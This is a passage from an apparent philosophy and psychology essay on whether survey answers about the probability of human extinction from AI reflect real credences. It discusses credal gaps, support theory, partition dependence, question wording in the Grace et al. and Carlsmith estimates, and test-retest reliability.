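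So if we don't know how much the respondent cares about strangers, their credence could be anywhere between 1 in 27 million and 0.06%, a range of more than four orders of magnitude. The whole range is still below 2%, so a survey answer of 2% doesn't match how they spend their money. The example also makes the inference easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that they maximise expected utility, that they trust the measures to work, and that someone has made them these offers. For a real person we would have to rely on votes, donations and career choices, which are much harder to put a price on.

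One response is to accept the whole range as the complete truth about what the respondent believes. Elliott describes this as the usual view when several interpretations tie for best. We can then say only what is true on every interpretation in the range. For example, we might be able to say that the respondent thinks extinction from AI is less likely than rolling a six. Lewis was willing to accept some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly. But if two different sets of beliefs and desires both fitted perfectly, he would have concluded that we hadn't yet found all the principles of interpretation.

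A more basic limit, which Elliott points out in the 2017 paper, is that we can't easily tell from people's preferences which claims they have credences about. If the nurse would pay nothing to reduce the risk from AI, the reason might be a tiny credence, a lack of concern, or no credence at all.

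## Allow for having no credence at all

A nurse who would pay nothing to reduce the risk of extinction from AI may have no degree of belief about whether it will happen, not even a vague one. Such a credal gap is hard to spot because, when a pollster asks for a probability, someone with a gap may shrug just as someone would who has an opinion but can't or won't put a number on it.

### Comparing the risk with a coin

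A credence of 0.5 is a definite opinion, although people often treat "I have no idea" as another way of saying "fifty-fifty". Someone with a credence of 0.5 in AI extinction thinks it exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin, and slightly less likely than heads on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic* gives the example of whether the number of hairs in the city of Mannheim is odd. Hardly anyone has a view on this before reading about it. Most people would then go straight to 0.5, because the number must be odd or even and nothing favours either.

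An imprecise credence is a different state again, which philosophers usually model as a set of probability functions that each give precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members' opinions together represent one person's beliefs. On a standard reading, the person definitely thinks whatever all the members agree on. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) has no exact credence in someday finding a four-leaf clover, but thinks it less likely than a coin landing heads and more likely than pigs flying.

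Suppose someone's credence in human extinction from AI ranges from 1 in 30 million to 2%. The whole range is below 50%, so this person can say that extinction is less likely than a fair coin landing heads. They can't say whether it is more likely than a given person's death by lightning (1 in 300,000), because that probability falls inside the range.

If the range runs from 0 to 1, the members of the set also differ on whether extinction is more likely than heads. Someone in this state declines to rank the two, even after thinking about it. Someone with no credence at all hasn't ranked them yet, but may do so readily when asked.

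Finally, some people refuse to answer. An employee of an AI company may privately put the risk at 10% but tick "prefer not to answer". This person still thinks extinction is less likely than a coin landing heads, and might tell a friend so.

| State of mind | Before anyone asks | Asked whether extinction is less likely than heads |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.5 | Thinks them equally likely | "No, equally likely" |
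| Range from 1 in 30 million to 2% | Thinks extinction less likely | "Yes" |
| Range from 0 to 1 | Ranks neither above the other | "I can't rank them" |
| Refusal, with a credence of 10% | Thinks extinction less likely | "I'd rather not say" |
| Gap | Has made no comparison | May make one on the spot |

The question about the coin can't confirm that someone has no credence, because hearing it may be enough to make them form one. People can also make some comparisons without having a credence. For example, anyone can see that extinction from AI is no more likely than extinction from any cause, because the second includes the first.

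### Claims that never came up

The simplest argument that people can lack a credence altogether is that they can't have an opinion on something they have no concept of. Friedman (2013) points out in *Suspended Judgment* that cavemen had not suspended judgment about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. Likewise, no one in 1700 had a credence in extinction from AI.

Friedman adds that people lack opinions on many claims they could easily understand. For example, before reading the paper, most readers were not suspending judgment about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967. However, a supporter of dispositional credences could say that those readers already had a rough credence about the walk, just as most people already have an opinion about whether a giraffe would fit in their kitchen. So someone who has never considered a claim lacks a credence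 in it only if what they know would not lead them to roughly the same answer however the question came up. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents may have had no credence, since their median fell 600,000-fold in the other format, but people with a vague belief could have produced the same result.

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Hájek argues that even a perfectly rational person can lack a credence in some propositions. He tells readers that a coin is fair and asks how likely it is to land heads if he tosses it fairly. The answer is clearly 1/2. But readers know nothing about whether he will toss it, and he sees no reason why they should have a credence about that.

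People can have a credence in one thing given another without having a credence in either. For example, someone may be certain that there will be no Olympic Games in 2104 if AI wipes out humanity by 2100, and still have no credence that AI will do so. Talking fluently about the consequences of human extinction from AI therefore doesn't show that a person has any view on how likely it is.

Hájek also proves that any assignment of probabilities to uncountably many claims has uncountably many trouble spots. A trouble spot is a claim that gets a probability of zero, an infinitely small probability, a vague one or, where there is a gap, none at all. The theorem removes one reason for ruling gaps out, the idea that a tidy theory of probability would give every claim an ordinary number. It doesn't show that everybody has gaps, because an assignment's trouble spots could all be of the other kinds.

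Hájek rejects modelling a credence gap as a committee that disagrees about everything, because each member of the committee has a credence and the person with the gap has none.

### Being undecided

People who have studied the arguments about AI and can't make up their minds have suspended judgment. Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right and takes more than considering a question and forming no belief. Friedman imagines asking two readers whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One realises they have no evidence and suspends judgment. The other starts thinking about it, but a plumber calls and they drop the question. Neither has a belief about the jury, but only the first reader is agnostic. *Suspending is believing* (2021) defends a rival theory, that suspension is a kind of belief, but even it distinguishes an agnostic's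 neutral opinion from having no opinion.

*Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (Del Rio, 2022) develops an argument of Friedman's against giving agnostics a credence somewhere near the middle of the scale. The argument uses an urn that holds an unknown number of marbles, each red or blue. Since we know nothing else about the urn, we can reasonably suspend judgment about whether any given marble is blue, and also about whether they all are. Suppose that suspending judgment meant having a credence between 10% and 90%. If we give each marble a 50% chance of being blue, independently of the others, the chance that four marbles are all blue is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, which is below that range. Even if the range started at 1 in 10,000, the chance that fourteen marbles are all blue would fall below it.

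A defender could widen the band to cover every credence between 0 and 1, but then people could believe only what they were certain of. Del Rio objects that people believe their car is where they parked it while admitting that someone could have stolen it.

If a researcher says "I'm agnostic about AI extinction", we shouldn't record their credence as 50%. It could be far lower, and it may not be precise. But they do have one, because they have considered the question and reached a view.

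### Believing without a credence

A person might also firmly believe that humanity will survive this century without having any credence in it. Moon (2018), in *A New Puzzle About Belief and Credence*, shows that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- A person has a credence in something if and only if they have a matching belief about how probable or possible it is, such as "it will probably rain".
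- Anyone who believes something also has some credence in it.
- A person can believe something without having any belief about how probable or possible it is.

If credences require thoughts about probability and plain beliefs don't, a person can have the belief without the credence. Moon and Jackson treat credences as beliefs about probability, so this is a serious possibility on their view. People who treat credences as dispositions can avoid this conclusion by denying that credences require such thoughts.

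A grandparent who plants an oak for their great-grandchildren may take it for granted that people will be around to sit under it, without ever having wondered how likely that is. If a survey then asks them for the probability of extinction, they have to turn that assumption into a number. Zero may express more certainty than they want to, and any other answer requires them to decide how much doubt to allow.

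### Do choices rule out gaps?

Many decision theories rule out gaps because they assume *completeness*, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage's theorem, for example, assumes it.

But the theorem doesn't show that people can rank every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief, the economist John Maynard Keynes had already argued in 1921 that people can't give every probability a number, and he wasn't sure that they could always rank probabilities either.

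We can't treat a missing credence as indifference either. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets should choose whichever one we add a dollar to, but someone who has no idea how the tickets compare may find the choice just as hard as before.

A supporter of completeness can reply that people have to choose anyway. A legislator must vote for or against an AI treaty or abstain, which is also a choice. A legislator with no credence in the danger can't use expected utility theory to decide. This is a good reason to form a credence before the vote, but it isn't evidence that the legislator already has one. Failing to act doesn't always reveal a credence, since people in 1700 didn't prepare for AI and had no credence about it.

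Forcing someone to choose between bets yields an exact figure for their credence whether or not they had one beforehand. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if Hájek tosses the coin, and another pays $100 if a spinner lands on red, which covers half the dial. If the person chooses the coin ticket, we enlarge the red area to three quarters of the dial, and if they choose the spinner, we shrink it to a quarter. We then ask again and keep adjusting. Each choice halves the range of credences that fit, so after ten choices the range is 1/1,024 wide, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who picked tickets at random would get an equally exact figure, because the procedure halves the range whichever ticket they pick.

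Even a thoughtful person may create a credence while choosing. They might reason that philosophers who mention coins rarely toss them, settle on about 10%, and choose consistently from then on. They had no reason to think about the matter before the first choice. Hájek doubts that a coerced answer would reveal anything about the person's earlier state of mind.

### Where a first credence comes from

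Conditionalization can't supply a credence in a proposition to someone who has none, because it derives new credences from old ones, and that person usually lacks the old credences required. They have to get a starting value from somewhere else.

One suggestion is to divide credence equally among the possibilities when nothing favours any of them. This works for the hairs in Mannheim, but it gives absurd results when people don't know how to divide up the possibilities. Either AI wipes out humanity or it doesn't, so the rule gives extinction from AI a probability of 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% each to a pandemic and nuclear war, so the three add up to 150%, although humanity can be wiped out only once. In *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, del Rio describes someone called Philo who has a ticket but doesn't know whether it is a lottery ticket, how many other tickets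 there are or whether any of them win. A person who has just heard of extinction from AI is in much the same position.

Another suggestion is to start with the whole range from 0 to 1, so as not to favour any answer. Rinard shows that this can make learning impossible. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green, or exactly a tenth of them are. If r is a person's credence that they are all green, then after drawing one green marble and putting it back, their credence should be

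r / (0.1 + 0.9r)

A starting credence of 0.5 rises to about 0.91 after one green marble. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values between them still fill the whole range. Someone who starts with the full range will still have it after drawing four billion green marbles in a row, even if the range leaves out 0 and 1 themselves. But someone whose range starts at 1 in 30 million and ends at 2% can learn quickly. After eight green marbles, their range runs from about 77% to almost 100%.

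*Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) describes a more flexible kind of rule, a *confirmational commitment*, which specifies the credences that go with each set of things a person might fully believe. Someone with such a rule could form a first credence by applying it to what they already know. But Levi holds that these commitments are neither true nor false, so two people with the same knowledge could follow different rules and start from different credences. Levi also separates being committed to a belief from having the dispositions that go with it. Similarly, a person's rule may commit them to a 2% credence in AI catastrophe that they have never had.

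A person's existing credences do limit a new one. If the nurse's pension shows a credence of at most 20% in extinction from any cause before 2055, the nurse's first credence in extinction from AI by then shouldn't be higher than 20%. But both 2% and 0.002% are within that limit, and the pension gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Halfway through thinking

A person may also give a number before they have finished working out what they think. Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* describes a detective, Fletcher, investigating a murder for which someone has framed Fred. At first Fletcher is 90% confident that Fred did it. After thinking harder about the same evidence, Fletcher notices that it doesn't fit together and lowers this to 2%. Staffel calls the 90% a *transitional attitude*, one held while still working out what the evidence shows, and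 the 2% a *terminal attitude*, one reached when that thinking is done.

Transitional attitudes are less stable than terminal ones, and people are less willing to act on them or use them to revise other beliefs. People who are asked for an answer too early often say "I can't tell yet", but sometimes they have to answer. In another of Staffel's examples, a logic student called Una is 80% confident that a formula is always true and wants to check it with a proof, but she runs out of time and writes down the answer anyway.

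Suppose a bus driver first hears of extinction from AI in an online survey. Until the question appears, the driver has no credence in it, even though they firmly believe people will still be around next year. The question reminds them of a film, and 20% seems about right. Then they think somebody would switch the machines off, and 5% seems closer. There are twelve more questions, and the form won't continue without a number, so the driver types 2%.

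The driver's answer may be sincere. Staffel thinks transitional and terminal credences are the same kind of attitude in different roles, so the driver may really have had a credence of 2% when they typed it. But like Una, the driver stopped because they had to answer. Another respondent might have had the same thoughts, typed the same number and considered the matter settled. According to Staffel, whether an attitude is terminal depends on the reasoning procedure a person is following, so the same credence could be provisional for the driver and final for the other respondent, and the data would not show the difference.

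If the driver's shift starts and they never return to the question, they may lose the 2% credence and again have none, much like Friedman's reader after the plumber called. If they remember the number and repeat it over dinner, they may keep believing it, and a later survey could then find a credence that the first survey prompted them to form.

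## Describe the outcome differently

If the bus driver had a credence in human extinction from AI before the survey, the wording of the question should have made little difference to the answer. "AI wipes out humanity" and "AI wipes out humanity through a plague, through a war or in some other way" are true in the same circumstances. Researchers can therefore change only the description of the outcome and see whether people's answers change.

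People's probability estimates often change when the same outcome is described differently, at least when the questions are about crimes, illnesses and other familiar matters. One influential explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call a description of an event a *hypothesis*. Each hypothesis A has a *support*, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B must be true, the person's judged probability of A rather than B is

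P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that, for some respondent, "AI causes human extinction by 2100" has a support of 1 and "AI does not cause human extinction by 2100" has a support of 49. The respondent should answer 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) explains that support can come from data, such as a country's murder rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles a typical engineer.

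*Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of the ways the outcome could happen. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the theory allows them to have different support:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

The list has at least as much support as the single word because it may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more vivid. In the 1994 version of the theory, the support for a list equaled the sum of the support for its items. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) changed this to "at most the sum", because people sometimes give a list less support than the total they give its items separately.

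Suppose a survey now describes extinction from AI as happening "through an engineered disease, through a war fought with autonomous weapons, or in some other way", and each route has a support of 0.6 for our respondent. If the support adds up, the answer rises to 1.8 / 50.8, or about 3.5%. Under the revised theory, the list could have any support from 1 to 1.8, so the answer could be from 2% to 3.5%.

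Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the survey lists ways for humanity to survive, such as a ban on dangerous systems or a breakthrough in controlling them, the support for survival might rise from 49 to 70. The respondent would then put extinction at 1 / 71, or about 1.4%. So a survey designer could get answers between 1.4% and 3.5% from the same person about the same outcome. That range is small compared with the 600,000-fold fall in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

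### Estimates that add up to too much

When Tversky and Koehler asked about causes of death, people gave natural causes a higher probability if the question listed them as heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Respondents might have taken the list as a hint that these causes were common. To rule this out, the researchers had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no clue to how common that number of children was, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

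Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern among 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Respondents learned that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology and had taken a certain course, then estimated the chance that the student had one particular major. They did this for every combination of four courses and four majors, with a different student's name each time so that they wouldn't feel obliged to make the numbers add up. The four estimates for any one course should total 100%, but only 7 of the 115 respondents had totals of 100% or less.

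The totals were higher for courses that suit a social scientist, such as statistics, than for courses that don't, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the *enhancement effect*. They suggest that when the evidence for psychology is strong, people pay less attention to each of the other majors inside the vague alternative "not psychology". In their model, the alternative keeps only a fraction w of the support its members would have separately, and w shrinks as the support for the hypothesis in question grows:

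w = 1 − b × s(A)

If b is 0.1 and each of the four majors has a support of 1, then w is 0.9 and each major gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 3), or 27%, for a total of 108%. If new evidence raises every major's support to 5, then w falls to 0.5 and each gets 5 / (5 + 0.5 × 15), or 40%, for a total of 160%. All four estimates go up, although the evidence doesn't favour any major over the others.

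Something similar could happen with AI. News of a sudden leap in AI's abilities makes it easier to imagine AI causing extinction, but also AI curing most diseases. A pollster who asked only about extinction might record a rise in perceived risk, even if the good outcome had come to seem more plausible by the same amount.

People who know a subject well also show these effects. Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' and options traders' probability estimates added up to more than they should. Windschitl (2002) found that smokers' estimates of their own risk of dying from lung cancer depended on whether the question listed other possible causes of death. Most smokers have presumably thought about lung cancer before, so an answer that changes with the description doesn't prove that the person had no earlier opinion.

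### Details that make an outcome seem less likely

More detail doesn't always raise an estimate. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted three times that unpacking an outcome would raise estimates, but found the effect only twice. In one of those two cases, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than a trial that "will not result in a guilty verdict", perhaps because they forgot about hung juries when the description didn't mention them.

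Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 students in Britain and the United States descriptions like that of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others answered a version of the question that included either a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an unlikely one ("horses or some other types of pets").

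| Wording of the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Typical example | 57.3 |
| Unlikely example | 44.6 |

Two more groups memorised a list of words that included one of the examples, then answered the question without an example. Both averaged about 55, so the example of horses lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, likewise found that naming typical examples made no difference, while naming atypical ones lowered people's estimates. They think people already understand a general description in terms of typical cases, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing, while mentioning horses may stop people from thinking of more plausible animals. People also gave death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower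 probability than death from "a disease".

If this is right, listing ways for AI to cause extinction could move the public's answers in either direction. Someone who already thinks of killer robots learns nothing new from reading about them. An unfamiliar route, such as AI systems gradually taking over the food supply, could raise that person's estimate if it sounds more plausible than robots and lower it if it sounds less plausible.

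Estimates also depend on how varied the listed examples are. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. Some people read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, varied examples led to higher estimates than similar ones. Three Eastern European cities may mostly remind people of other Eastern European cities. Similarly, listing three engineered diseases might lead to lower estimates of AI risk than listing a disease, a war and a power cut.

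Describing an event in more detail, or "unpacking" it, can also make it seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which this often happened, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. People seem to take the extra effort of understanding a complicated description as a sign that the event is unlikely.

Another result conflicts with the formula itself. If one group judges A rather than B and another judges B rather than A, the two probabilities should add up to 1, because both have the same denominator:

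s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked some people how likely it was that alcohol has a lower freezing point than petrol, and asked others how likely it was that petrol has the lower one. The average answers added up to less than 1. Most people know very little about either freezing point. They probably found little evidence for the claim they were asked about and gave it a low probability, without noticing that they had just as little evidence for the other.

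A respondent who knows nothing about AI catastrophe could easily give a low probability to "AI will wipe out humanity", and would have given an equally low one if asked about "humanity will keep advanced AI under control". These two statements don't cover every possibility, so a fair test would use exact opposites, asking one group for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and another for the probability of no such extinction. If the two groups' average answers added up to well under 100%, a low estimate of extinction would partly reflect ignorance rather than optimism.

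### Seven kinds of flea

Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) found another way that detail can lower an estimate. In one of their experiments, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered infection. Some read that all of the risk came from one kind of flea, and others that seven kinds contributed 8%, 10% and so on, adding up to the same 58%. Those who read about seven kinds rated the infection as less likely, on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The same thing happened in all 13 experiments, and Karmarkar and Kupor argued that seeing several low numbers makes people think "unlikely" thoughts.

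In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the data and found that in most of the experiments, the majority of people who saw several probabilities still answered near the correct total, but a small group gave extremely low answers and pulled down the average. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people, 192 of whom passed an attention check, and asked them to explain their answers. The extra detail had no effect on people who mentioned the 58%, but it had a strong effect on those who didn't. Some had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them, which gives about 8.3%.

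In a further experiment, people answered separate questions about catching the infection from "a specific flea" and from "any type of flea". The seven figures lowered only their answers about a specific flea. Ingendahl and colleagues accept that the effect is real but attribute at least part of it to people misunderstanding the numbers.

A report that gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by each of five separate routes could have the same effect. Most readers would probably see that the total is about 5%, but a few might think it is 1%. If a survey then asked all the readers for the overall risk, this mistake would affect the mean more than the median. It would also be weak evidence of what they believed before reading the report, since nobody in the flea experiment could have had an earlier opinion about an invented infection.

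### Dividing up the possibilities

Any question about probability divides the future into possibilities, and the division can affect the answer. This effect is called *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over the events a question lists. They suggest that a typical person starts by giving each listed event the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know about each one.

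*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief about the listed events. In a simple version for AI, a respondent whose evidence alone would lead them to say 2% might give that figure a weight of 90% and an even split across the listed events a weight of 10%.

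| Possibilities in the question | Share for AI under an even split | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI; no extinction from AI | 1 of 2 | 6.8% |
| Extinction from AI, a pandemic, nuclear war or another cause; no extinction | 1 of 5 | 3.8% |
| The same list, with AI divided into three routes | 3 of 7 | 6.1% |

With only two possibilities, this respondent could never answer below 5%, even if their evidence suggested a chance of one in 30 million. The many people who answer 0 in surveys about extinction don't think this way. But others might, which could help explain why some give several per cent without a strong reason to expect extinction.

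*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, found support for partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than expected. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that when people gave a range instead of one number, its lower and upper limits also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. So someone who says the risk from AI is "between 1% and 10%" may have put that range together during the survey, just as they could have with a single number.

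Answer boxes also divide up the possibilities. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience seven, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", and used the middle of each box to calculate averages. Before the talk, the average was 50.5%, the median was in the 40–60% box, and 57% of answers were at 40% or higher. Ticking boxes at random would be expected to produce an average of 50%, a median in the same box, and about the same share of answers at 40% or higher.

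The audience may still have had opinions. About 61% ticked the same box again after the talk, compared with one in seven if they had ticked at random, though some may just have remembered their first answer. People with strong and opposing views could have produced the same spread. But these boxes would give an average close to 50% even if nobody had an opinion, so the average alone is poor evidence that people believed the risk was that high.

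### A narrower question with a higher answer

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the wording of the question affected estimates of AI catastrophe. The 1,321 researchers asked the broad question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Those asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%.

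The narrower question covers only some of the disasters in the broader one. For example, it leaves out a dictator who uses obedient AI to wipe out humanity. Anyone who gave the narrower outcome a higher probability would be contradicting themselves. Psychologists call a similar mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it implies.

Support theory suggests a reason for the difference. Researchers who read the broader question have to come up with ways AI might cause extinction themselves, while the narrower question names a cause that many will have heard of. A probability of 5% means extinction has 1/19 as much support as the alternative, and 10% means it has 1/9 as much. If the alternative had the same support in both groups, mentioning loss of control would have roughly doubled the support for catastrophe.

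The evidence is limited because each researcher answered only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. People also tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can double when a fairly small share of them move from one to the other. And some researchers may have read "AI advances causing" extinction as excluding disasters for which humans would be to blame, in which case the question meant to be broader wasn't broader for them.

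Even so, readers should be careful with the claim that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, because the survey got 10% with a wording that should have produced the same figure or a lower one.

### Six premises or three

Breaking an outcome into steps that must all happen can lower an estimate of its probability, whereas listing alternative routes, any one of which is enough, tends to raise it. Carlsmith worried about the first effect when multiplying the probabilities of the six premises behind the 5% estimate. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to push the result down. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises, 28% with twelve and 12% with twenty, however strong the argument is.

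Carlsmith mentions two other ways to go wrong. People may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. For example, someone who struggles to picture AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage may not think through how much worse the world's prospects would be by then. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises was false, so Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the total.

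As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. They were that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, and that the unsafe ones will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith also turned both versions round, so that they argued for humanity avoiding the catastrophe, and got about 95% each time.

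This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Carlsmith deliberately made the numbers consistent across the versions. He also says that the exercise probably did little to remove bias, since the six premises were already familiar. A better check would be to give each version to a separate group of people who had seen neither. If the group with six premises reached much lower overall probabilities, the number of premises would be influencing the result.

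An argument with fewer premises can still mislead people by obscuring how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes do require many steps. If the two groups disagreed, we would know that the number of premises affected their answers, but not which group was closer to the truth.

### An attitude to the wording

If people attach probabilities to descriptions, someone can have a long-held attitude to one description of AI catastrophe and none to another. For example, a programmer might have thought for years that companies will eventually lose control of their AI systems, and would have put the chance of a disaster from this at about 10%, but never have connected this worry with the phrase "human extinction from future AI advances". The programmer would report an opinion they already had if asked about losing control, but might type 5% after a few seconds' thought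 if asked about extinction.

It would then be misleading to say the programmer had a credence in the event itself. They had a view about one description of it and formed a view about another when the survey prompted them. A defender of dispositional credences could reply that people often fail to connect what they know, and that the programmer had a credence in extinction all along but needed the right wording to express it. This is plausible if the programmer, on seeing both questions, immediately says that 5% must be too low because they had forgotten about losing control, but less plausible if they see that the two answers conflict and don't know which to change.

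Support theory can also describe what a person has before a survey, even if they have no number. Koehler and colleagues think people judge a hypothesis by forming an overall picture of it, rather than by adding up estimates for its parts. That picture depends partly on the question and partly on what the person already knows. Someone who has read about AI for years and someone who has only seen a film may both form their number on the spot, but the first person has many more reasons beforehand, and their number depends much more on them.

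## Ask the same person twice

If a person's number depends mostly on reasons they already had, they should give roughly the same number when asked again in the same words a month later. If they made it up from whatever came to mind, the next answer could be very different. Because the response format and the description of the outcome stay the same, any change must come from the person or from something they have learned since.

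### Centre and scatter

Few people will give exactly the same answer every time. Suppose researchers ask three people for the probability of extinction from AI on five occasions:

| Respondent | Answers |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 4%, 6%, 5%, 3%, 6% |
| Builder | 0.01%, 20%, 1%, 50%, 0.5% |
| Dentist | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% |

The teacher's answers scatter around roughly 5%. A natural explanation is that the teacher has a credence of about 5% and reports it with some *noise*, or random variation. The builder's answers average about 14%, but another five answers could easily average 2% or 40%, so there is no sign of a credence behind them. The dentist's answers vary least, but the dentist may simply remember typing 5% before.

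*Test-retest reliability* measures steadiness across a group, usually as the correlation between people's first and second answers. If each answer is a steady personal value plus independent noise, then

reliability = variance of steady values / (variance of steady values + variance of noise)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Log odds are the best scale for small probabilities because they keep a few large answers from dominating the rest. Suppose people's steady values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Reliability is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 if the noise has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, but only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 if the noise has a standard deviation of two orders. When reliability is zero, a person's second answer is, on average, no closer to their own first answer than to a stranger's.

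The correlation between people's first and second answers can be misleading. It would be low if everybody had a firm credence very close to 5%, because people would hardly differ except through noise, and it could be close to 1 even if everybody halved their answer the second time. Researchers therefore also need to report how far each person's answer moved.

### How far repeated answers move

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case differed by no more than 10 percentage points 62% of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

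The doctors had no credence about any of these patients before reading the case. Their answers were fairly steady because they used the same medical knowledge each time. Steady answers therefore show that a person has a reliable way of reaching a number, but not that they had reached one before the first survey.

Mellers and colleagues treat consistency as a "silver standard" for judging people's estimates when nobody can check them against the truth. They tested it without repeating any questions, by asking people what numbers a phrase such as "almost impossible" could plausibly stand for and counting a narrower range as more consistent. For that phrase, the average range was 15 to 17 percentage points wide among superforecasters and 30 to 33 among undergraduates. They also looked for *discrimination*, which means giving different answers to cases that differ. The dentist, for example, may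 type 5% for AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes alike, which would be perfectly consistent but have nothing to do with AI in particular.

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Hal Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who did so after three weeks. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

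| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Part of this gain is pure arithmetic. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two guesses, then

((e₁ + e₂) / 2)² = (e₁² + e₂²) / 2 − (e₁ − e₂)² / 4

The error of the average therefore can't be larger than the mean error of the two guesses. The real finding is that the average also beat the first guess, the better of the two, which wasn't guaranteed. By the same formula, a student's two guesses typically differed by about 16 percentage points when the second came immediately and 19 when it came three weeks later. These gaps probably exaggerate how much people vary, since the instructions told students to give a different answer the second time.

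Few of the students can have had a figure for American airports in mind, yet their second guesses contained some information that their first guesses lacked. This fits the idea that people draw each answer from a range of values that seem plausible to them. Averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by only 8% when the second came immediately, because most of the error was common to both guesses and averaging can't remove shared error. Someone who averages two of their own estimates of AI risk will likewise lose some noise but keep any bias that comes from answering in percentages. It is also unclear whether waiting helps. In the 2008 experiment, averaging improved on the first guess by more when the second came three weeks later, but Steegen and colleagues found almost the same improvement with and without a delay.

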